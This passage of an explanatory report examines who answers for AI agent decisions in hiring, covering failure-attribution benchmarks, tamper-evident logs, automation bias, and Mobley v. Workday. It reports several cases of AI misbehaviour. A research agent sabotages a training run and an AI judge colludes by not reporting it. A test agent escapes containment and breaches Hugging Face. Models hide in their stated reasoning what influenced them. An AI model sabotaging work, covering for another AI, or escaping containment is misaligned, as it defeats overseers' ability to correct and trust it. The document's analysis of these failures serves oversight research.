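| Zheng and colleagues, best model in each column | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

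The rows are only roughly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes a score by more than three points. A specially trained system, *ASCon* (2026), reaches 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps, but on different test data.

Part of any score may also come from a shortcut, because a method can do well by learning where in the log errors usually occur, without analysing the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled step as the main confound in these tests, so it reports accuracy as a gain over guessing from position.

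*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible causes, depending on what one thinks the correct strategy was, and that investigators should return a set of causes with a reason for each. The two main benchmarks already use different rules for choosing the cause. Suppose the recruiting tool has a component that checks filters for fairness, and it lets the twelve-month filter through. Zhang and colleagues would pick the step that added the filter, because it came first, whereas Chen and colleagues would pick the failed check, because the run could still have recovered until then. Both rules are reasonable, and a better trace would not settle which one to use, because they reflect different views about what each component was supposed to do for the others.

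The scores measure how well automated investigators perform, but a forum can also use human experts. Three experts examined the Who&When logs in about 84 hours in total, or less than half an hour per log. An employer or a tribunal could give that much time to one disputed rejection, but nobody could do so for every search a large employer runs. Hiring is also harder to investigate because no answer key lists the five best maintenance engineers, whereas the benchmark runs failed at questions with known answers. A run that unfairly excludes somebody may look like a complete success in the log.

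### Records made for disputes

Developers keep most logs for debugging, and a party with money at stake may doubt them because somebody could have altered or deleted an entry. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a system for such disputes, mainly for fleets of factory robots. Each component signs every command it sends, lists the earlier messages that prompted it, and states what effect the command should have. At regular intervals, the system computes a fingerprint over all recent messages and publishes it, so anyone can detect a later change to them.

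After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then works out which of the remaining commands the outcome depended on, and reruns the incident with the supposed cause changed. If the harm happens anyway, Audita drops the accusation. Each cause receives a grade:

grade = 1 / (commands that would have to change together + other commands that must be held fixed)

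This helps with the case of the two hiring tools. Each would have excluded the engineer on its own, so neither supplier appeared to have contributed. Du and Chen would count the pair as the cause and give each tool a grade of one half. The grades measure how much the outcome depended on each party, and they need not add up to one.

Audita also separates causing harm from breaking a duty. If the employer had registered a rule requiring the search component to display every filter, and the component had not done so, Audita would report both a breach and a cause. Without the rule, it would report only a cause. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed the registered duties, findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. The verdict therefore depends heavily on whether someone decided in advance what each component must do.

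In a test with language models solving school mathematics problems together, Du and Chen compared each method's grades with the correct ones. The error was 0.589 for a language model acting as judge, 0.223 for the best competing method, and 0.159 for the version of Audita that was not given the right answers. In simulated robot accidents, forged entries in an unsigned log caused an innocent party to be blamed in all 450 trials. With the signed version, the verdict did not change. Deleting entries made Audita's verdict less precise, but Audita flagged every deletion.

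Automated judges also tend to blame someone when they should not. In accidents that were nobody's fault, the language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Zhu and Pu found something similar when they gave models detailed records that fitted two origins equally well and told them to abstain in such cases. Claude Opus 5 still named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to rule out alternatives before answering reduced Claude's rate to zero but did not change DeepSeek's or Qwen's. An employer that asks a chatbot to read the trace and say who was at fault could therefore get a confident answer that the evidence does not support.

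All of Audita's evidence comes from simulations and test pipelines, and Du and Chen computed the "true" grades with the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. The results therefore show that Audita applies the theory accurately, but not whether a court would accept it. Audita's advantage also depends on rerunning the events. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary judges. Exact reruns require a fixed copy of the model and its settings. A vendor that rents a model over the internet usually has neither, so it would have to rerun the search many times and report how often the engineer was excluded.

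Hu and colleagues want records that people can use both before and after harm occurs. Their "explicit provenance" would link each component to the party that built or maintains it, and document what that party knew or should have known at the time. It would also estimate, during a run, how likely the run is to end badly. They built preliminary monitors that convert logs to a standard format and look for patterns that precede failure. On four benchmarks, the learned monitors outperformed both random scoring and a language model without special training.

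In web-browsing runs where the agent had typed an unsuitable search query, one monitor gave a warning about a quarter of the way through, with a risk score of 0.51. Hu and colleagues attribute this pattern to a skill developer who failed to specify the limits of a search, but that is their own inference. The monitor had learned only that such queries often come before failure. Such an early warning could still help a recruiter, who might check the filters before any invitations go out.

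### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The employer might simply ask the agent why it left the engineer out. The agent will probably give a sensible reason, such as a lack of recent experience. But a language model generates this answer as it does any other text, from what is in its context, and the reason can be plausible even when something else led to the choice. The reasoning a model writes before acting is better evidence because it may shape the action, but it can omit things that influenced the result.

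*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be different.

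In 2026, Zheng and colleagues asked small open models to find the failing step in Who&When logs, and separately trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the answer from the models' internal activity. On the short logs, one Qwen model with seven billion parameters named the right step in 11% to 14% of cases, depending on the prompt, while the probe found it in 47.6%. So a model may process information that its answer does not reflect. The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled examples and might have picked up where errors tend to occur in the logs. The models were also analysing another system's failure, so the experiment does not test whether they report their own reasons accurately.

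The employer can establish how the engineer was excluded without knowing why the model added the filter. The trace contains the query, including the filter, and anybody can check that the filter removes a person with a fourteen-month career break. The employer would be in a worse position if the agent had read all 900 profiles and given the engineer a low score with a paragraph of reasons. It could then rerun the scoring with the career break removed to see whether the score rises. Repeating this over many profiles would give good evidence about how the system treats career breaks, although it might not establish what happened in the original run.

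### Evidence held by somebody else

In practice, the records may be split among several organisations, rather than all being available to the employer as assumed so far. The employer may hold the request, while the vendor holds the plan and the instructions, the developer holds the record of the model version, and the company that runs the profile database holds the query. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot, with Ana Jankov, 2026) argues that EU law is getting better at establishing which organisation has the legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

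Piernot observes that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but often keep no record of which version of the model ran, how it was configured, what prompt and documents it received, or which thresholds and later processing steps turned its output into a result. This is a practitioner's account and gives no figures for how common the problem is, but the missing fields are much the same as those whose absence made attribution fail in the experiments. Delay makes the problem worse because a hosted model may change. An employer that investigates the engineer's complaint after six months may be testing a different system from the one that ran the search.

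Records that were never created cannot be recovered, but when the vendor holds records and will not release them, the employer could have made access a condition of buying the product. The vendor may have understandable reasons to refuse, since a full trace can reveal its instructions to the model, which competitors would like to see, and the personal data of the other 899 people. An independent examiner who reads the trace in confidence might satisfy both sides. This arrangement would not require changing the model.

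### Accountability before the agent acts

Even a perfect trace explains the exclusion only after it has happened. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026), a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that this is too late. A human recruiter considering quietly discarding everyone with a career break knows that being found out could damage their own career, and that knowledge affects the decision. An agent has no career or reputation to protect. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down, but nothing that happens later gives it a stake in the choice, and the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry.

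DeBardeleben accepts most of the argument that an AI agent, like an autopilot, need not fear punishment because the law can hold the company responsible. But the company's liability does not by itself stop an agent from taking a shortcut in a particular case, so the company needs controls that operate before the agent acts. DeBardeleben's list includes narrow permissions, a test environment, independent approval for sensitive actions, logs that nobody can alter, refusal when authorisation is unclear, and a way to undo mistakes. The component that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves or audits it.

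A second model may not be an independent check on an agent, because it can share the agent's judgments. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. An AI judge read the trace but declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection. Similarly, a recruiting agent and its reviewer might both treat a career break as a sign of a weak candidate. A reviewer with different information, such as a comparison of who passed and who failed the filter, would have a better chance of noticing that the agent was screening out people with career breaks.

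DeBardeleben offers an argument but no measurements, and seems to assume that fear of consequences deters human staff fairly well. Unlike the agent, the person who grants its permissions has a career and can expect questions about those permissions later. Fear of consequences can therefore influence that person's decision about whether the agent may add filters without showing them to anyone, even though it can't deter the agent from adding one. This works much better for harms the person could have anticipated than for others.

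The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why records of those earlier decisions matter. In July 2026 an agent in an internal OpenAI security test escaped its test environment and compromised the platform's systems. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over several days. But OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, reduced its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. OpenAI made those choices before the agent acted, so even a complete list of its actions would not include them. To trace an outcome to a person, the records also need to include who set the permissions, who approved them, and what they knew about the risks.

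### Which gaps come from the model

Zhu and Pu came close to testing what happens when the model stays fixed and everything else changes. With the same runs and the same models as investigators, changing the record raised the best accuracy from under 1% to 97%. When an employer cannot find the origin of a filter because nobody stored the query, the gap comes from the logging. Shared credentials produce a similar gap, which separate identifiers and tokens would close. A vendor's refusal to release a trace comes from the terms of the sale. Fixing these problems does not require a better understanding of how language models work.

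Some of the difficulty comes from the model itself. Nobody can yet reliably determine why it chose one filter or candidate over another, its own explanation may omit what actually influenced the choice, and a rerun may produce a different one. The poor results on natural failures, even with complete records, suggest that long runs by cooperating agents are hard to interpret. It is unclear how much of this difficulty is permanent, since scores rose so much in about a year and some of the remaining disagreement is about which step to blame.

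The gaps that come from the model matter most when the employer's defence or the engineer's complaint depends on the reason for a choice, and less when the question is who allowed an agent to make such choices unseen. For the twelve-month filter, a token, a stored query and a record of who approved the settings would show who that was, and an employer could have had all three with the model it was already using.

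## Human approval and who takes the blame

Organisations that let agents take part in consequential decisions usually address concerns about accountability by naming a person. That person may be an approver, who accepts or rejects each action before it takes effect, or an owner, who answers for an agent's conduct in general without reviewing each action. A recruiter who checks five invitations and clicks "send" is an approver, and employers who say that their recruiters make the final decision are relying on this kind of approval. *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us*, a trade column in Enterprise AI World, recommends that every agent have a named owner who is accountable for its behaviour as well as its benefits. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

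Naming somebody gives a forum a person to question. It does not guarantee that this person could have prevented the outcome.

### What an approver needs

Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability has to rest with at least one person who has both decisive control over an outcome and an informed understanding of it. London Business School's *Who's in charge* gives a more practical list for people who oversee AI systems: time, authority and understanding. Understanding requires both the relevant facts and the skill to judge them, so an approver needs time, information, competence and the power to refuse.

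The recruiter looking for a maintenance engineer needs enough time to open each profile and not just read the agent's summary. The recruiter also needs the competence to see that a career break is little indication of whether someone can repair machines, which requires knowing the job well. Finally, the recruiter needs the power to refuse, which a "reject" button alone doesn't provide. A recruiter who must explain every refusal to a superior, or who misses a daily target by checking carefully, will hesitate to use it.

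Information is the requirement most obviously unmet in this case. A recruiter who sees five names on the approval screen may notice that one is unsuitable, but cannot notice the engineer, because the twelve-month filter removed that profile before the list was made. An extra hour with the same screen would not help. Approving what an agent proposes is a poor check on what it has left out, and in hiring, the people left out are the ones with a complaint.

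### Four hundred recommendations a day

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an agent makes 400 recommendations a day to invite or reject applicants. Of these, 5%, or 20, are wrong in a way that a careful reader of the application could detect. One reviewer has six hours a day for checking, which allows 54 seconds per recommendation. Assume that a ten-minute review detects 80% of the errors it covers, and a 54-second glance detects 20%. Then:

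share of errors caught = share of all errors that are in the reviewed cases × detection rate

| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer glances at every case | 400 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| One reviewer studies a random sample | 36 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 7% |
| One reviewer studies 36 cases that another check has flagged, which include half the errors | 36 | 10 | 8 | 40% |
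| Twelve reviewers study every case | 400 | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Under the first arrangement, a reviewer approves every decision, and 16 wrong ones go out each day under the reviewer's name. The random sample catches the fewest errors, but over 20 working days the reviewer would study 720 cases and find about 29 errors, enough for the agent's owner to estimate the error rate and change the settings. Flagging works best for a single reviewer if the flags point to the right cases. Twelve reviewers would catch most of the errors but might cost as much as having people screen the applications instead.

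Everything here depends on the assumed detection rates. Two recent experiments give some idea of how people actually perform.

### How closely people follow a recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system even when other information contradicts it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested something close to it in hiring. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 participants recruited online in the United States. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. These four had about equally good work histories. The fifth résumé came from a different occupation and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

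Every participant first chose without AI advice. In three further scenarios, a simulated AI recommended candidates evenly, with a moderate racial preference, or with a severe one. The moderate preference either matched or reversed the bias the researchers had measured in real language models. In the severe version, the AI recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other. The preferences fitted American stereotypes about race and high- or low-status jobs for some participants and contradicted them for others.

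Without advice, participants picked a majority of White candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. When the simulated AI moderately favoured White candidates, choosing them in about 74% of cases, participants did so in 75%. When it recommended only White or only non-White candidates, participants followed it about 90% of the time. They resisted slightly in these extreme cases, but with moderate bias Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between what the AI recommended and what participants chose.

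Little reduced the effect, and previous experience of hiring made no measurable difference. Participants who thought the advice was good or important made more biased choices, but those who thought it was poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. This shifted choices by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but it was a trend in which no single comparison was statistically significant. The shift also concerned which candidates people preferred overall, so it is not good evidence that the test made anyone less dependent on the AI.

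The participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody got or lost a job. The design also made the advice easy to follow. With four similar candidates for three places, participants had to leave out somebody suitable, and the recommendation gave them a way to choose. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment does not show that people would accept obviously bad advice.

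But the same feature makes the result cast more doubt on approval as a safeguard. A participant who followed the AI in one scenario had not necessarily made a mistake, because the discrimination was visible only across many decisions. A reviewer who looks at one shortlist at a time may find nothing wrong. Somebody has to compare the outcomes for different groups, which is a separate job from approving shortlists.

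### How often people let agents act unchecked

The best current data come from programming, where people use agents heavily. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command or take a similar step. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent proceed without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more often as they gained experience.

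Other kinds of organisational decision appear to be at an earlier stage. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) cites a global survey in which 10% of organisations had handed decision-making powers to AI, and respondents expected the share to reach 35% after three years.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

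Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose. But they were professionals who knew that someone was evaluating them, and the danger was easy to see. If the reviewer of 400 recommendations did as well as the average tester, they would catch fewer than three of the 20 errors, or one at the rate for long sessions.

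However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Many of these rejections probably express a preference rather than correct an error, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, people seem to engage more with an occasional question about what they want than with a stream of requests about how to do it. This favours showing a recruiter all the search criteria in one short list before the search runs, instead of asking about each step.

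How an employer describes an agent may also matter. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University. Managers in personnel and finance had 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained errors. The researchers told them the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague called Alex, or an AI team member called Alex-3.

Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference. But in organisations that already had "AI employees", managers who thought they were checking Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those who thought it came from a tool. They also relied more on further reviews by others and placed more of the accountability on the AI. This effect appeared only in a subgroup, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, calling an agent a colleague leads managers to check its work less and shift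 blame to a system that cannot be held accountable.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the name "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure though they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation that chose it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

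The reviewer with 54 seconds per case is in this position. When a rejected applicant complains, the record correctly shows that the reviewer approved the decision, but it may omit how many other decisions the reviewer approved that day and who set the workload. Unlike a responsibility gap, a crumple zone leaves the forum with somebody to blame, but it is the wrong person. The forum may then stop looking for the manager who could have changed the arrangement.

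Some approvers deserve the blame they get and are not crumple zones. It is fair to blame a recruiter for leaving the filter in place if they saw it, had time to think about it, knew it was irrelevant and could have removed it without penalty.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) describes what it is like to answer for an AI system, based on interviews of about an hour and a half each with 16 American workers: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. It distinguishes three roles for the AI. As an "assistant", the AI advised doctors, who kept both the decision and the accountability. As a "manager", it assigned shifts or made recommendations that staff were expected to follow. As an "arbiter", it decided whether a customer got a loan, and a bank employee had to explain the decision.

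The bank employees had become what Lee and colleagues call "explainers-of-record". One said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another could not explain why only one of two friends in very similar situations got a loan. Two branch managers described customers who went bankrupt after medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers' experience suggested that the system had misjudged these customers, but they had little opportunity to add this context to the system or change its result.

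Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain answerable for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI. The employees' requests were modest. They wanted reasons they could pass on to a customer, including what would have to change for a different result, and a way to record exceptional circumstances.

In some jobs, people who formally had the last word were also less free to refuse than they appeared. A recruiting director explained that the AI's recommendation had become the starting point, so that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An approver who has to justify only disagreement will agree more often than the evidence warrants, even with plenty of time.

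The study is small, and only the five finance workers had to answer for decisions the AI had made. Each role also corresponded mostly to one industry, so the differences between roles may come partly from working in banking or medicine. Most of the systems handled loan approval, scheduling or medical support and were not agents that plan over many steps. The bank employees said they had to explain decisions, sometimes to unhappy customers, but did not describe being disciplined or sued over them. The interviews are therefore good evidence that workers must account for decisions they do not control, but weaker evidence that they suffer the consequences.

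A larger field study had similar findings. SmarterArticles reports that Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and found that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions the workers had not made. Having to explain decisions tended to push workers into accepting the AI's answer if they had no continuing chance to learn from the people who heard their explanations.

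### The case for naming an owner

Many experts nevertheless think organisations must make a named person accountable for what an agent does. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review, a business journal, and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of specialists whether they agreed that governance is bound to fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. According to SmarterArticles, 29 experts responded. Of these, 17% strongly agreed, 55% agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

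The majority's main reason was that people build agents, deploy them and profit from them, so describing an agent as the one who decides helps those people avoid blame. Amit Shah, who runs the company Instalily.ai, called the "autonomous decision maker" a "governance fiction". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, saying governance does not necessarily fail when it treats agents as decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management rejected the idea for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others. The article recommended naming an accountable human for every decision.

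The better argument for having an owner is that the prospect of being questioned later can make a person, though not an agent, more careful before the agent starts work. A head of recruitment who may have to face a tribunal has a reason to keep the tool switched off until it displays its filters and stores its searches. Without an owner, each department can assume that another one has checked. It is also fairer to blame this kind of owner than a reviewer, because the owner can change the settings, hire more reviewers or cancel the contract.

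Neither the Washington experiment nor the interviews tested whether naming an owner makes deployments safer. The panel offers expert opinion, and agreement with its statement does not establish that the practice works. A person can believe that agents should not count as decision makers and still doubt that a named owner will improve the agents' decisions.

The discipline can also go wrong if an owner who fears blame adds an approval step and gives it to a junior employee. This puts a signature on every decision and shifts blame from the owner to the employee without improving the decisions.

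The panel article partly addresses this problem in its next recommendation, to "govern the system, not the agent", so that responsibility also reaches the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it should do. SmarterArticles sees a tension here, because naming one person is much easier than arranging shared responsibility. The two recommendations are compatible if the named person controls the budget and the settings, and the vendor and the developer still answer for their own parts, but they conflict if the named person is whoever happened to click "approve".

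### What speed and scale cause, and what employers choose

An agent's speed rules out prior approval only when the action cannot wait. In recruiting, interview invitations can wait until somebody has read the list and the criteria behind it, even if the agent searches, scores and writes messages within a few minutes, too fast for anyone to follow every step. Speed is therefore seldom a good reason to skip approval there. It is a good reason when delay does harm, for example when an agent has to stop a fraudulent payment within seconds. People can set limits for such an agent in advance and review its actions afterwards, but they cannot approve each one.

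Scale is a harder problem to solve. If checking a recommendation properly takes about as long as judging the application without help, an employer has to leave most recommendations without careful review to get the expected labour savings, however good the model is. The problem is smaller for errors that are quick to verify, such as a missing licence, and larger for judgements about who is "best". Reviewers also become less attentive when they handle many similar requests, as the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests.

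Much of the rest comes from staffing. Employers decide how many cases each reviewer gets, whether careful checking makes it harder to meet a target, and whether refusals need extra justification. Cost can also discourage people from asking for help. In the comparison group of Wiles's experiment, 98% of managers asked for an extra review when it was free, but only 45% did when it had a cost.

The vendor and the employer also choose what the reviewer sees and when. They can show the filters and a sample of the people the tool excluded, or only the final names. They can ask the reviewer one question about the plan or fifty about individual steps. They could also have reviewers judge some applications before seeing the agent's recommendation. This is worth trying because participants in the Washington experiment chose evenly between White and non-White candidates for high-status jobs when they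 had no advice. But the experiment did not test whether people keep to a judgement they made independently after they see a recommendation.

None of these changes requires a different model, and together they could let one reviewer catch many more errors. But a reviewer still could not carefully examine 400 recommendations in six hours. Some wrong rejections will still go out after a glance or no review, and responsibility for those fairly belongs to whoever decided how many such errors to accept in exchange for the saving.

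## Hiring: employers, software vendors and rejected applicants

Rejected applicants usually learn the outcome from an email, and they cannot tell from it whether a recruiter read the application, whether software scored it, or who decided how carefully anyone should check. Derek Mobley says he received more than a hundred rejections from employers that used Workday's recruiting software, and he sued Workday in February 2023. *Mobley v. Workday* is now a closely watched American test of whether a vendor is legally responsible for hiring outcomes, but after almost four years no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anybody.

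### A lawsuit that named no employer

Workday's recruiting product collects and manages job applications. An applicant who clicks on an advertisement may arrive at a Workday page on the employer's website, create an account and upload a résumé. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree and has worked in customer service and IT support. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarizes his allegations that he had applied for over 100 jobs through such pages since 2017 and got none of them. One was at Hewlett Packard, where he said he was already doing a very similar job on contract. He said he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

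*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, points out that Mobley's original complaint named no employer. Suing the vendor made sense as a matter of proof. One rejection from one employer shows very little, because employers turn down most applicants, but all of Mobley's rejections involved Workday's software. He still has to show that his qualifications do not explain the pattern, since his résumé was also common to every rejection.

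Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. She found it unclear "what or whose specific use" of the tools was discriminatory, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024). Mobley filed a more detailed version in February 2024.

### How a vendor can be the employer's agent

The federal laws that Mobley relied on forbid discrimination by employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In this legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf. The possible agent here is the company Workday, and calling it an agent does not imply that its software plans or pursues goals.

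In July 2024 Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had alleged that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than only applying each employer's criteria "in a rote way". Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from an outside recruiter who reads résumés by hand, because the vendor's liability depends on the function the employer delegated.

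She also limited which software vendors count as agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejects everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent.

The ruling came at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Lin therefore decided that a company doing what Mobley described could be liable, but not whether Workday had done it. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Those claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, regardless of intent. Mobley must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity.

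At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who buy it. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could claim it had discriminated intentionally. If the vendor were not liable either, Lin wrote, apparently nobody would be. She called this "the very gap" that liability for agents is meant to close.

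This is a gap in liability, not a responsibility gap in the philosophical sense, because the imagined vendor had control, foresight and a bad motive, and so could easily be blamed. It was unclear whether the statute covered the vendor, and Lin resolved that by interpreting two words, with no change to any software. Her example helps less in the more common case where nobody meant to exclude anyone. Disparate-impact law covers that case, but only for protected groups and only if the evidence exists.

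### Who belongs to the group, and how large it is

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a larger group (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". People must choose to join a collective action of this kind. The bar for preliminary certification is low, and the main effect of certification is that possible members receive notice of the case. The defendant can ask the court to break up the group once more evidence is in.

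Workday objected that nobody could belong to the group, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to the company's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations", and to a feature called Candidate Skills Match. This feature compares the skills it extracts from a job posting and an application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Even with only four grades, it is hard to say which ones amount to a rejection. Lin wrote that a "low" result could count as being denied a recommendation, but left the two sides to negotiate whether "fair" or "good" could as well.

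Lin also defined the injury broadly. To seek a court order against the practice, members of the group need to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms, not that they would have got a job or were even qualified for it. Claims for money may require them to show more.

Sources disagree about the scale of the case. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Workday said its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software, while Chang describes the same number as applications processed. Both accounts go back to a brief that Workday filed in early 2025. The sworn declaration behind it says that customers "received more than 1.1 billion applications" between 2020 and 2024. The rejection figure is extrapolated from Mobley's own estimates, which Workday used to argue that the group would be unmanageably large. Mobley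 had estimated 266 million applications and 24 million job offers for 2023, a difference of 242 million, which comes to roughly 1.1 billion over about four and a half years.

So the evidence better supports the word "received". Neither version measures how many people the AI features affected, because many customers never switch those features on and one person may apply hundreds of times. Lin called Workday's number a rough estimate that ignored the limits on the group. Just over 15,000 people have joined the group.

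In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants assessed by HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case history, records that Lin deferred that question to the later stage, when the court would decide whether to keep the collective together.

### The 2026 orders and Workday's reply

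By 2026 other named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, and he had added claims under California law. Workday asked Lin to dismiss parts of the new complaint, arguing among other things that the federal age law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected that argument in her order of 6 March because courts and regulators had accepted such claims for years, as the employment lawyer Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. But she dismissed the California claims because the plaintiffs had not shown a connection with the state. She also dismissed the disability claim of a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the plaintiffs had not explained in the complaint how screening software could detect either condition.

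The plaintiffs corrected both claims, and Lin let them proceed on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report the reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California, and under California law it would be directly liable for its own part in any discrimination, so the plaintiffs would not first have to prove that a customer was liable. The revised disability claim alleged that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin struck out two additions the plaintiffs had made without permission, including a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures to hire its own staff.

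The allegation about medical leave resembles the case of the maintenance engineer whom a recruiting agent excluded over a fourteen-month career break. A gap in a work history can be a proxy for illness, childcare or age, so a system that penalises gaps can penalise all three without having any information about them. But a career break is not a protected characteristic under the laws at issue in *Mobley*. The engineer would have to show that the filter disadvantaged a protected group, such as women. An applicant denied an interview for a bad reason that affects all groups equally may have no claim.

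In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on the age claim. The plaintiffs now also want to represent classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, Workday opposes the classes and describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". In the other, it asks Lin to break up the age collective, which would leave its members to sue separately. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

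Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the case. It also says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants anywhere are rejected or hear nothing, so the declarations would look much alike even if the features lowered older people's chances. A useful test would compare success rates by age, with and without the features.

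Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not run such a test, because the data the parties obtained contains no ages, and that the expert also declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. In 2025 Lin had suggested using graduation years to estimate age, but Mobley and another plaintiff testified that they left such dates off their applications. Mobley said he feared that employers would use them to work out his age. Omitting the dates makes bias harder to prove, though it may have protected the two applicants from a biased reader.

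| Question | Plaintiffs | Workday | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes | At most job by job | Lin has ruled that it can |
| Does the software reject people by its own criteria? | Yes, as the speed and timing of rejections suggest | No, customers set any automatic rejections | Undecided |
| Did the AI features score the people in the collective? | Yes | No evidence for most of them | Undecided |
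| Did the features disadvantage older applicants? | Yes | No evidence, and no data on age | Undecided |

### Controlling a system one cannot inspect

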